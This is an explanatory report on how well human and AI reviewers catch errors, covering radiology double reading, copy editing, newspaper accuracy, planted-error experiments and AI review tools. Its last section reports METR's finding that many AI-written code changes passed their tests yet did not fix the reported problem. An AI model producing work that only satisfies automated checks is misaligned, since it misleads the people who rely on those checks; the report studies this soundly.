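Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, reviewed 46 studies of double reading, in which two radiologists read the same scan. They left out screening programmes and the checking of trainees' work. The two readings differed significantly in 0.4% to 22% of cases, and minor differences were much more common. The lowest figure comes from specialists who re-read emergency head scans, and the highest from a children's hospital that re-read scans of patients referred to it. Geijer and Geijer did not calculate an average because the studies defined a significant difference in too many ways.

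Three more recent studies fall within that range. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* (Crone, VanZant and colleagues, 2025) looked at injured patients who arrived at a US trauma centre with scans that another hospital had already read. *Clinical impact of routine second‑opinion reading of [¹⁸F]FDG‑PET/CT* (Lijnen, Vierling and colleagues, 2026) followed 600 Dutch patients with newly diagnosed bladder cancer. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants checked the scans that trainees had read overnight.

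| Scans | Source | Readings differed | Difference affected care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal and pelvic CT after an injury | A 2002 study in Geijer and Geijer | 30% | 2.3% |
| Body CT of cancer patients | A 1999 study in Geijer and Geijer | 17% (major differences only) | 3% |
| Trauma patients from other hospitals | Crone and colleagues | 24.9% | 8.6% |
| Bladder cancer | Lijnen and colleagues | 5.5% (changes of cancer stage only) | 3.7% |
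| Trainees' overnight CT and MRI | *Accuracy of Provisional Reports* | 14.5% | 5.6% |

Most of the differences did not change the patient's treatment, and "affected care" covers a wide range of effects. In 12 of Crone and colleagues' 26 serious cases, the second reading led only to another scan, but five patients had surgery because of it and two had a procedure guided by imaging. One of the injured patients, a 27-year-old, had been in a car crash. The first report did not mention a tear in the tissue that supplies the bowel with blood, and surgeons had to remove 30 cm of dead bowel.

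The bladder cancer figures are lower partly because the two Dutch centres re-read every scan that came in from outside. Other studies have often covered only scans that a doctor wanted checked, which are likely to be the difficult ones. The rate also fell over time at the larger centre, from 8.4% in 2015–2020 to 3.3% in 2021–2024. Lijnen and colleagues conclude that re-reading everything may not be worthwhile, and suggest concentrating on patients whose first report raises suspicion about the lymph nodes. If the centres had stopped re-reading altogether, about one patient in 27 would have received a different treatment recommendation. Some of these changes were drastic. One man's first report attributed a bright spot on his rib to an old injury, but the second reader suspected that the cancer had spread there. His doctors then recommended drugs alone instead of local treatment aimed at a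 cure, and the later course of his illness supported the second reading.

Second readings also take a lot of time. Geijer and Geijer cite Norwegian hospitals where double reading covered about a third of scans and took an estimated 20–25% of all working hours. They too favour reserving double reading for high-risk examinations, and think hospitals might gain more by sending each scan to a specialist in the first place.

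### Which reading was right

Radiologists disagree with themselves about as often as with each other. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes an experiment in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own, so a second reading that changes a report does not necessarily correct it.

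Many studies nevertheless treat the second reader as correct, so they count every difference as an error caught. Better studies check the readings against surgery, tissue samples or the patient's later course. At the children's hospital, the second reading was more accurate in 90% of the cases with a final diagnosis. In another study from Geijer and Geijer's review, which covered brain and spine scans, the figure was 84%. Lijnen and colleagues could check 25 of their 33 differences, and the evidence supported the second reader in 20. The second readers, who were mostly specialists and could often see the first report, did well, but between a tenth and a fifth of the checkable changes may have made the reading worse.

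Double reading generally finds more disease but raises more false alarms. In a study of breast MRI, it increased sensitivity, the share of cancers flagged, from 80% to 91%, but reduced specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, from 88% to 81%. If 1,000 women had this scan and 20 of them had cancer, one reader would find 16 of the cancers and two readers about 18, while the number of healthy women called back would rise from about 118 to about 186. Whether the extra detections justify the extra callbacks depends on what happens to these healthy women, whom sensitivity alone does not count.

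The rate of disagreement also depends on whether the second reader has seen the first report. Crone and colleagues cite earlier CT studies that found major differences in 2.0% of cases when the second reader had seen it and 12.1% when the reader had not. Some of that gap may be due to anchoring, which biases the second reader towards the first opinion. Readers who know what a colleague thought may also have less reason to dispute a borderline finding. Either way, a second reader who starts from the first report is not a fully independent check.

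If both radiologists overlook a tumour, their reports agree and the comparison counts the case as a success. One of the trauma studies in the review found that the second reader had missed injuries in 14 patients. Finding errors like these requires information from outside the two reports.

Because women return for further rounds of breast screening, researchers can count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two rounds after a screen that did not detect them. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compared single reading with double reading by eight radiologists. Adding a second reader raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%, finding 37 more cancers but also leading to 148 more referrals. Two breast specialists found 25 of those 37 cancers, so the benefit depended heavily on who the second reader was. Two readers still did not detect nearly a third of the cancers,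 although some may have been invisible at the time or have grown afterwards. Double reading also lost one cancer that the first reader had flagged, which the pair dismissed after discussion and which was later diagnosed as an interval cancer.

Trials of AI in breast screening, such as Sweden's MASAI, count interval cancers for the same reason. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* describes a quicker method used by a provider to a national lung screening programme. The provider takes a random 5% of the scans that its radiologists reported as negative and gives them to different radiologists. Without this check, it might be two years before anyone looked at those patients' lungs again. The second group can still miss what the first group missed, but the sample does not depend on someone having already noticed a problem.

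### What radiologists miss

The most widely used classification of radiology errors comes from Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*. They reviewed 656 examinations from a US Army medical centre in which a radiologist had missed a diagnosis that was found later, and sorted the 1,269 errors by cause. The table gives the main categories, with percentages from Brady's review, and relates them to the six error types used here.

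| Category | What happened | Share | Error type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The abnormality was visible but not in the report | 42% | Omission |
| Satisfaction of search | The radiologist found one abnormality and missed another | 22% | Omission |
| Faulty reasoning | The radiologist blamed the wrong cause | 9% | Often implausible in context |
| Location | The abnormality was outside the area of interest | 7% | Omission |
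| Satisfaction of report | The radiologist relied too much on an earlier report | 6% | Varies |
| Earlier scans | The radiologist did not consult them | 5% | Often implausible in context |
| Clinical history | It was inaccurate or incomplete | 2% | Wrong input |

At least 71% of the errors were omissions, and nearly all of the missed findings were visible in the images. This is fairly good news for model evaluations, because an evaluator with scans and confirmed diagnoses can measure how often an AI system overlooks a fracture or a second tumour without knowing anything about the hospital. Far fewer of the recorded errors depended on the patient's history or earlier scans.

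The sample exaggerates the difference, though. Kim and Mansfield started from delayed diagnoses, so they had little chance of seeing false alarms, or errors that a surgeon queried the same afternoon. Some of the "visible" abnormalities in any such collection are also visible mainly to people who know where to look. Brady cites a study in which radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41% when they did not know about the later findings, and in 75% when they did.

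Checking the written report cannot replace checking the images. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* evaluates a system that reads only the text. Its error categories include a finding that the radiologist describes but leaves out of the conclusion, a conclusion that contradicts the description, and "left" for "right". They do not include an abnormality missing from the whole report, since nothing in the text would reveal it. A system could score very well on this task and catch none of the under-reading that makes up the largest group of errors in Kim and Mansfield's record.

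In 196 of the 656 cases (30%), radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. They may simply have repeated the first mistake, but a previous report that lists no abnormality can also make the next reader less inclined to look for one.

### Checks around the reading

A small shadow on the lung matters more if it was not there two years ago, and a radiologist who opens only today's scan cannot know that. But a radiologist who reads the old report instead of the old images may repeat an error in it. Kim and Mansfield attributed 6% of errors to relying on an earlier report and 5% to ignoring earlier scans.

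Clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy only slightly in a test that Brady describes. Five experienced radiologists read a set of X-rays without any history, then read them again with it five months later, and their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. History can also mislead. If the referring doctor writes "probable Crohn's disease" on the request, the radiologist may take a mass in the bowel for inflammation and not consider cancer. However, the test used X-rays with an established right answer, so it could not measure the effect of a history that shows the doctor has asked for the wrong examination.

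The technologist may catch a mistaken request before any radiologist is involved. Suppose a doctor requests an X-ray of the left wrist, but the patient arrives holding their right wrist. The technologist phones the doctor, who corrects the request, and two radiologists later agree about the right wrist. Their reports don't mention the phone call. If the technologist had followed the original request, two radiologists could have agreed just as well about a healthy left wrist. They could also agree about a scan filed under another patient's name. *Systemic Error in Radiology* (2017) argues that the profession underestimates failures outside the reading itself, including inappropriate orders and wrong contact details for the referring doctor. In this report's terms, an inappropriate order is a wrong task, and comparing two readings is a poor way to find one.

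The last of these checks is a conversation between the radiologist and the treating doctors. At a regular meeting, a surgeon might point out that the "new" scar on a scan is from an operation in March. Brady reports that frequent contact like this improves diagnosis and treatment, and recommends formal meetings because informal visits interrupt radiologists while they are reading other scans. In the Dutch study, Lijnen and colleagues had a panel decide whether each change of treatment came directly from the second reading or from the wider discussion at the meeting. Their 3.7% includes only changes that came directly from the second reading.

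Some errors get past everyone even though they could be spotted from the text alone. Brady's department approved a report on a big toe that contained the phrase "mild metatarsus penis various", presumably produced by voice-recognition software. Radiologists used to have typists, but many now proofread their own dictation.

### What copy editors change

Researchers can find a similar record in publishing by comparing the manuscripts that authors post online with the published articles. These manuscripts have usually passed peer review already, so the comparison isolates what the publisher's editing added.

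In *Author's version vs. publisher's version*, Wates and Campbell (2007) informally compared authors' versions of articles with the published versions at Blackwell, a publisher examining its own work. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing, reports their results for 189 articles from 23 journals. Of the changes, 42.7% concerned incorrect or missing references, 34.5% concerned typing errors, grammar or style, and 13.6% concerned missing data. Only 5.5% altered the meaning of the text, and none materially altered an article's conclusions.

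So more than three quarters of the changes were to references or to the surface of the text. Many of the style changes hardly count as correcting errors, since a journal may prefer "since" to "because" or have its own date format. The reference corrections matter more to anyone who tries to follow a citation, especially now that language models have put invented references into print. In the six types, missing data and missing references are omissions, most typing errors are plain slips, and a badly organised sentence is hard to use later. The 5.5% could include several types. Because it is a share of changes, not of articles, an editor can't use it to work out how many articles in a hundred would be published with a different meaning without copy editing.

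An edit that changes the meaning of a text does not always make it more accurate. *Open access and accuracy* (Goodman, Dowson and Yaremchuk, 2007) compared 24 pairs of manuscripts and published articles in biochemistry and the social sciences. It found many small differences in readability and a few potentially confusing errors, but sometimes the manuscript was more accurate. In two cases the publisher had introduced an error that left out technical details readers needed to judge the conclusions. No error affected the validity of the data or results. In a message to a mailing list that year, Goodman added that significant errors were most common in tables and figure legends, and that publishers were "important but not essential".

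Authors check the copy editor's work when they read the proofs, and can undo bad edits. In his Scholarly Kitchen post, Phil Davis describes spending hours with a co-author reversing a copy editor's changes, including rewritten sentences that could have changed the meaning of their results. Comparing the manuscript with the published article would not reveal these edits, because they were made and reversed between the two versions.

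The post also covers a small study by Sandy Thatcher, a former director of Penn State Press. Thatcher asked copy editors to compare manuscripts in Harvard's online archive with the published versions. Most of the problems were minor, but the editors also found wrong quotations, wrong citations and errors in tables. One manuscript lacked its conflict-of-interest statement and its list of funders. Davis considered that the most serious problem, because readers might judge a drug study differently if they knew who paid for it. The omission leaves no gap in the argument, so a reader would have to know what a complete article contains to notice it. Harvard's authors may write cleaner manuscripts than most.

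Editors disagree about whether copy editing catches substantive errors. In a 2009 exchange on a librarians' mailing list, Thatcher cited an editor of scientific articles who checks the arithmetic in tables because scientists often get sums and averages wrong. Stevan Harnad, who had edited a journal for 25 years, replied that copy editors there had caught "negligibly few" substantive errors. They differed partly over the meaning of "substantive", which Thatcher applied to wrong citations and Harnad did not. Harnad also expected software to do much of the checking of citations and quotations, which seems a fair prediction for 42.7% of Blackwell's changes.

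Software would have more trouble catching some of the errors that Morris (2009) reported from editing *Learned Publishing*, the journal that published both 2007 studies. Morris had often found text that disagreed with the figures, and occasionally an outright error that only someone who knew the field would notice. In this classification, errors of the last kind are implausible in context. Morris called the evidence "purely anecdotal", and it does not show how many such errors got through.

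### Errors that newspapers print

Researchers have counted the errors left in published newspaper stories by asking the people in them. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent 4,800 articles from 14 US papers to their main sources. *More errors in US newspapers* (European Journalism Observatory, 2006) reports that the sources found errors in 61% of the stories. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012), a later comparison with Europe, breaks down the US results. Sources who replied found at least one factual error in 48% of stories and something technically correct but misleading in 46.5%.

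The most common complaint, made about 27.9% of stories, was that essential information was missing. Sources also complained of distorted quotations (21.3%) and sensationalism (18.3%). Among the factual errors, misquotation was the most common, at 21.0%, followed by wrong headlines (14.7%) and wrong numbers (12.9%). Misspellings affected 10.0%. A copy editor who was not at the interview can correct a misspelling but cannot tell that the reporter misheard an answer. Copy editors often write headlines, so they may have introduced some of the headline errors themselves.

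Sources can be biased judges of errors. They blamed the reporter's lack of understanding in about a quarter of the faulty stories and their own misinformation in 0.9%. Earlier research found that reporters often stood by stories that their sources considered wrong. Sources may also call information essential because it flatters them, as when a mayor wants a story to include the mayor's achievements. They considered most of the errors small, with an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Errors in names are less open to dispute. For example, when the website of the Nieman Foundation at Harvard published an essay by Maier on uncorrected errors, the introduction misspelled the author's name as "Meier".

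Swiss papers had factual errors in 60% of stories, a higher rate than US papers. Porlezza and colleagues suggest, among other reasons, that European reporters tend to review each other's work, while at least two full-time editors traditionally read a US story before it runs. If that explains the difference, it is evidence for using specialist editors. But the Swiss sources considered the errors less serious, and may have been stricter in reporting them. The Swiss sample also covered only five papers.

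### Newspapers that cut their copy desks

Nobody appears to have repeated Maier's survey at a paper before and after it abolished its copy desk. The closest is a 2016 study by Justin Martin and Ralph Martins, summarised by the American Press Institute. They counted printed corrections at five newspapers for a year before and a year after the papers moved copy editing elsewhere, in four cases to the parent company. Corrections rose at the Raleigh News & Observer, fell at the Newport News Daily Press and did not change at the other three. Across all five, corrections of numerical errors fell from 312 to 259, while corrections of times and dates rose from 151 to 178.

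This is evidence that copy editors do not have to sit in the newsroom, and it counts against the idea that local knowledge makes an obvious difference. Somebody was still editing the copy, so it does not show that papers can do without copy editors. Printed corrections are also a weak measure of errors. Slate reports that in another of Maier's studies, only 23 of the flawed stories, less than 2%, led to a correction. Of the 130 sources who asked for a correction, only four got one. If a paper always corrected 2% of its errors, the number of corrections would still rise and fall with the number of errors, but it would be small and noisy. A paper that had cut its staff might also have fewer people to deal with complaints, and so might correct a smaller share of its errors.

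Accounts of actual cuts to copy desks are less reassuring. The Washington Post went from about 75 full-time copy editors in early 2005 to 43 in mid-2008, and CJR's *The Copy Editing Equation* (2009) reports that the Post's ombudsman linked the cuts to a rise in errors. The Orlando Sentinel's ombudsman had made a similar complaint almost two years earlier. In the mid-1990s, a few regional papers moved their copy editors into reporting or production teams. According to an essay published by Poynter (2017), too many mistakes got into print, headlines got worse, and some of the papers soon began to rebuild their copy desks. None of these accounts compares the papers with others that kept their desks. The Post was also losing reporters, and tired reporters make more mistakes for an editor to catch.

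The papers that rebuilt their copy desks presumably spent money to do it, so their editors must have thought the errors were bad enough to justify the expense. Other papers have not restored theirs. In *As copy desks vanish, ‘the stakes are higher’ for newsrooms*, Vento notes that the New York Times eliminated its copy desk in 2017 and the Texas Tribune laid off its own in 2023. Merrill Perlman, who once ran the Times's copy desks, told Vento that everyone who now handles a story has a vested interest in it. A copy editor had no stake in the reporting and read the story much as a reader would.

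The American Press Institute suggests giving the same article to an in-house copy editor and an outside one and comparing their corrections. This would separate the editors' skill from everything else that changes when a newspaper reorganises. It would still miss any error that both editors overlooked, unless the researchers had planted it.

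## Experiments that plant known errors

Researchers can identify errors that every reader missed by planting the errors themselves. They insert a known number of mistakes into a document that seems sound, send it through review and count how many the reviewers report. This gives a catch rate, which workplace records do not. The auditing studies of confirmation letters used the same design. Some experimenters instead plant wrong AI advice to see whether people follow it.

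### How many errors peer reviewers find

For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues altered three published reports of randomised trials and sent them to reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They removed the original names and locations and inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each report. The trials concerned ways of organising medical work, which a reviewer from any specialty could judge. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. After they reviewed the first paper, one group received a day of training, another a self-teaching package and a third neither.

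The trial enrolled 607 reviewers. According to a later analysis by the same team, *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (2008), they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. The small rise may not reflect improvement, because reviewers who stopped after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67), which left a slightly better group for the later papers.

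Training helped a little. On the second paper, the trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. About six months after the training, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the medical evidence, estimates the benefit at about half an error out of nine, with low certainty. That estimate comes from a single trial, probably this one, judging by the numbers.

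Reviewers found biased randomisation most often in all three papers. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, against less than 40% of those who did not. By contrast, Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context, such as a claim that nobody had tried an intervention before when several hospitals had. Human readers should have an advantage with such errors because they may remember the earlier work, but few of these reviewers can have known much about the setting, since the researchers had chosen general topics and removed the locations.

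A low count does not always mean that a reviewer failed, because an editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. In another BMJ test, the journal's editor, Richard Smith, put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom reported more than five. In a later letter to Times Higher Education, one of them described telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look for more.

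The reviewers in the trial also did better at judging the paper than at listing its faults. Of those who went on to a second paper, 70% recommended rejecting the first, which had nine major errors. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right verdict.

### Seniors and managers catch different errors

Audit researchers have planted errors in working papers, the files in which auditors record their tests and conclusions. They distinguish mechanical errors, such as a column that adds up wrongly, from conceptual ones, such as a test that does not address its intended risk. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, asked senior auditors and more junior staff to review hypothetical working papers. The seniors were more accurate on conceptual errors and the juniors on mechanical ones. Ramsay found a similar difference between managers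 and seniors in 1994, so auditors seem to pay more attention to concepts and less to arithmetic as they are promoted. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, found that seniors and managers also caught different errors in teams that specialise in one industry.

Harding and Trotman also combined the results of individual auditors into pairs. A junior and a senior did better than two seniors. Two seniors tend to find the same conceptual errors and miss the same arithmetic errors, so the second senior catches fewer of the errors the first missed than a junior would.

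Professional guidance has recommended that each rank look only for the errors it is good at finding, with seniors looking for mechanical errors and managers for conceptual ones. But Bamber and Ramsay report in *Workpaper Reviews* that specialised reviews do not make audits more efficient. One possible reason is that the two kinds of error are hard to separate while reading. A manager deciding whether an estimate makes sense has to follow the numbers anyway.

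Junior auditors may also need to do the work before they can check it well. In the dissertation *The effect of off-site audit work on the judgment quality*, staff auditors who had first prepared basic audit tasks found more planted mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. If an AI system prepares the schedules and juniors only review them, they may miss more of these errors. They may also not realise it, since *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that both junior and senior reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about errors.

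### X-rays of the wrong patient

Reviewers can also be bad at noticing that they have the wrong material. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (2019), by Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues, summarises three experiments in which readers examined chest X-rays, some of which simulated a mix-up between patients. Adding a photograph of the patient raised the share of mix-ups that readers noticed from 12.5% to 64% in one experiment, from 31% to 77% in another, and from 0% to 94.4% in the third. Three of the researchers, including Tridandapani, are affiliated with a company called Camerad Technologies, so they may have a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the increases are large, and readers took little extra time.

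A mixed-up X-ray is what this report calls a wrong input. Readers without photographs missed most of these errors, so being human is not enough to catch a wrong input. The checker needs something to compare it with, such as a photograph. Software might also provide a comparison. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* describes a way to recognise patients from their CT scans.

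Emory University Hospital in Atlanta then fitted cameras to portable X-ray machines. In one case, a trainee radiologist saw that the day's photograph showed a different woman from the one photographed six days earlier. The radiologist who read the earlier X-ray had missed the error and had not looked at its photograph. A technologist recognised the part of the hospital in the background and carried the photograph there, where a nurse identified the patient. *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions* reports that technologists also used the photographs to catch and correct some misidentified scans themselves.

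Mix-ups are much rarer in routine work than in experiments. Tridandapani and colleagues cite a study of 1.7 million examinations at a large academic institution that found at least 67 mix-ups, or about one in 25,000. Emory staff found two in roughly the first 8,000 examinations with photographs. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that many mix-ups were missing from older records.

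When errors are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the errors caught. Suppose radiologists given photographs catch 77% of mislabelled scans but wrongly suspect one in every 1,000 correctly labelled ones. If one scan in 25,000 is mislabelled, then in 100,000 scans they will catch about three errors and raise about 100 false alarms. A catch rate measured on planted errors doesn't include false alarms, so experimenters have to count those separately.

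### AI reviewers on research papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. The errors included faulty statistics, unsupported causal claims and missing information. Litvak used a language model to check whether each system's comments matched the planted errors. The table shows some of the results.

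| System | Errors caught | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Refine.ink caught 14 fewer than the best model, but it caught more of the errors that model missed than any other system did. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

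All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plan in advance and reported all their measures. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many comparisons and published only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about this, but did not test any human reviewers. Many real papers lack such statements, so human reviewers might not have asked either.

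Litvak did not count false positives, comments that flag something that is not an error. GPT-5.5 made more than 400 comments that matched no planted error. Some may have identified real faults in the original papers, and others may have been nonsense. The 11 systems and settings on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments in all, so an editor using all of them would have had to sort through about 364 comments per paper, many of them presumably duplicates.

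The score of 71 also depends on how hard Litvak made the test. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak replaced it with subtler errors, partly by deleting text. Litvak spot-checked the 100 errors but did not check them all by hand. The runs date from March to June 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

A larger experiment produced almost the same figure. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including mathematics, genomics and econometrics. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. The best system caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83.3% of false claims, but only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign.

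That is surprising, because a flipped sign is a simple mistake of the kind machines might seem best at catching. Part of the explanation may be that some of the changes were not errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged two to be correct and five to be ambiguous, concentrated among altered numbers and factual claims.

Members of the public also used OpenAIReview, and their votes on its comments give some idea of its false positives. They voted on 690 of 27,587 comments and disliked 283. A language model classified 109 of the disliked comments as false positives and another 49 as trivial. There were too few votes to work out what share of all the comments were wrong.

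### Students and AI models on financial documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on financial documents and counted false alarms as well as errors caught. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 4,123 errors in 973 mainly Chinese documents, such as contracts and research reports. General errors include impossible dates such as April 31. Financial errors include misused terms, such as "debt financing" for money raised by selling shares. Reasoning errors are contradictions and miscalculations, such as text reporting growth of 10.9% when the table shows 5.7%.

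Two second-year finance students checked a random sample of 100 documents. The best AI model in the main test was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

| Type of error | Found by students | Found by GPT-4o | Students' reports that were right | GPT-4o's reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 61% | 79% | 83% | 39% |
| Financial knowledge | 45% | 52% | 85% | 43% |
| Financial reasoning | 44% | 57% | 85% | 28% |

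GPT-4o found more errors of every type than the students did but raised many more false alarms. At these rates, in a batch of documents with 100 errors in total, the students would make about 61 reports, 51 of them correct, and GPT-4o would make about 178, 67 of them correct. Someone would have to go through GPT-4o's 111 wrong reports to catch 16 more errors than the students did.

The scoring makes GPT-4o look somewhat worse than it was, because a report counted as right only if it also named the correct type of error. In one document, GPT-4o flagged the use of "square meters per day" to measure waste incineration, but lost credit because it called this a formatting error instead of a wrong unit. On the other hand, He and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

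GPT-5 was more selective. On a small set of English documents, it found 50% of the errors, and 57% of the errors it flagged were real. The models did worse on longer documents. The best score on a combined measure of catches and false alarms fell from about 60% on short industry reports to under 10% on bond prospectuses.

### Are people the safety net?

These experiments give companies little reason for confidence in human checks, which they often cite to defend AI drafting. The average BMJ reviewer missed about seven in ten major errors, readers without photographs missed most mixed-up X-rays, and a 2024 model found more errors than two finance students. For some types of error, an AI reviewer probably already catches more than a typical human reviewer.

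The BMJ reviewers' 29% and GPT-5.5's 71% can't be compared directly, because the errors were different and Litvak adjusted their difficulty to suit AI systems. The human reviewers were volunteers writing a review, and they could stop once they had enough reasons to reject the paper. The AI systems had no such reason to stop. At its best setting, GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, enough to annoy the author and editor if they came from a human reviewer. Of these tests, only FinED-Bench had people and models work on the same kind of documents, and its human readers were students.

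Comparing one reviewer with a group is also misleading. Litvak's figure of 93 combines several systems, whereas the BMJ figure is for one person, and journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, together they would find about 64% of the errors. They would probably find fewer, because they would notice the same easy ones. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of three easy errors and an 8% chance of finding each of the other six. Each still finds 2.58 errors on average, but the three together find only about 4.2 of the nine, or 47%.

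These experiments also did not count the planted errors that only people found, so their catch rates do not show how many errors a human reviewer would catch that an AI reviewer missed. The nearest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who compared AI comments with official reviews of 70 real machine-learning papers. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about novelty and other matters that concerned the whole paper. They raised about nine points per paper that no AI system did. The AI systems commented on about 15 paragraphs per paper that no human mentioned, and most of those comments were about claims and technical details. People and AI systems clearly focused on different things, but nobody checked which of these comments were right.

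### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Experimenters can score only errors with a known answer, and they usually choose ones that a reader could detect from the document. In the study by He and colleagues, experts deleted any planted error that a reader could not identify from the context. The team also left out balance sheets and income statements, because errors in these often come from the underlying data, and checking them can require years of past figures. Reviewers therefore had no use for outside knowledge, such as a controller's memory that the company shut a warehouse in May. This probably makes human reviewers look worse than they are at work, where they can also ask the author questions.

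Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones because they contradict other parts of the document. An experimenter who changes the number of patients in a table from 40 to 60 may leave 40 in the text, whereas an author who miscounts the patients will probably write 60 in both places. AI reviewers are good at comparing distant parts of a document, so they may do better on the planted error than on the natural one. Nguyen and colleagues add that the AI models that wrote and checked their errors may have favoured mistakes that other AI models notice easily.

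Reviewers may also behave differently in an experiment. The BMJ's reviewers would not normally receive papers as bad as those in the trial. Some searched for the papers and found the published originals, then either assumed the work was good or looked harder for deliberate errors. Employers who plant errors in everyday work to monitor their reviewers can reduce these effects by keeping the errors rare and realistic.

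The mix of errors also matters, though sometimes only slightly. He and colleagues examined 50 real documents containing 187 errors and found that 54.5% were general errors, compared with 42.9% in their benchmark. Using the real proportions would raise the catch rates of both GPT-4o and the students by only two or three percentage points. This adjustment covers only the types of error in the benchmark and can't account for errors that nobody noticed in the real documents.

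Litvak considers using planted errors to estimate how many natural errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 10% of planted errors of some type, they probably also miss about 90% of natural errors of that type, so a researcher could estimate the total by multiplying the number reviewers find in real papers by ten. This assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. The method also fails for any type of error that no reviewer catches, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

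## Human judgment of AI work that passed automatic checks

Instead of inventing errors to plant, researchers can collect work that AI systems have produced, select what passed an automatic check, and ask people in the field whether they would accept it. If these reviewers have a good reason to reject something, they have found an error that the check missed.

### Code that passed its tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of this kind in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that a programmer later fixed. The AI system gets the report and the code before the fix, and writes its own change without seeing the tests. To pass, the change must make certain failing tests succeed without breaking tests that already succeeded.

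METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 changes that human programmers had written for the same set of tasks and that the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change, but they may sometimes have guessed, because AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember an old fix.

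The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes (about 32), although all of them were already part of the projects. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than the test scores, and the unadjusted scores were 34.9 points lower. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests in about 58% of attempts, and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So the maintainers accepted about two in five of the AI changes that had passed the tests, compared with two in three of the human changes.

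The baseline acceptance rate for human changes is rough because it rests on only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would still be large, at between about 16 and 30 points.

Maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, so some of their objections to AI code must be matters of taste. METR also asked them to rate how close each change was to being acceptable. The human changes averaged about 90%, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only small repairs. But taste does not explain the whole gap between the AI models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments. Even when METR counted every change that passed the tests and was rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were only about half their scores on the tests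 alone.

### Why the maintainers rejected changes

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the code was of poor quality, it broke something else, or it did not fix the problem. Poor quality is the usual complaint in code review, where about three quarters of recorded defects concern maintainability. Failure to fix the problem is more surprising, because the code had passed tests written for that problem. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many of the rejections were for functional errors of this kind.

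A change can pass its tests without fixing the problem if the tests cover only part of the problem. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on files with no data, and the test uses a completely empty file. An AI system could add a line that handles empty files and pass the test, while the program still crashes on a file that contains only column headings. A maintainer who has seen users' files would probably ask about the headings. The maintainers' reviews are some evidence that reviewers find bugs, including ones that tests have missed, although nobody checked whether the maintainers were right in each case.

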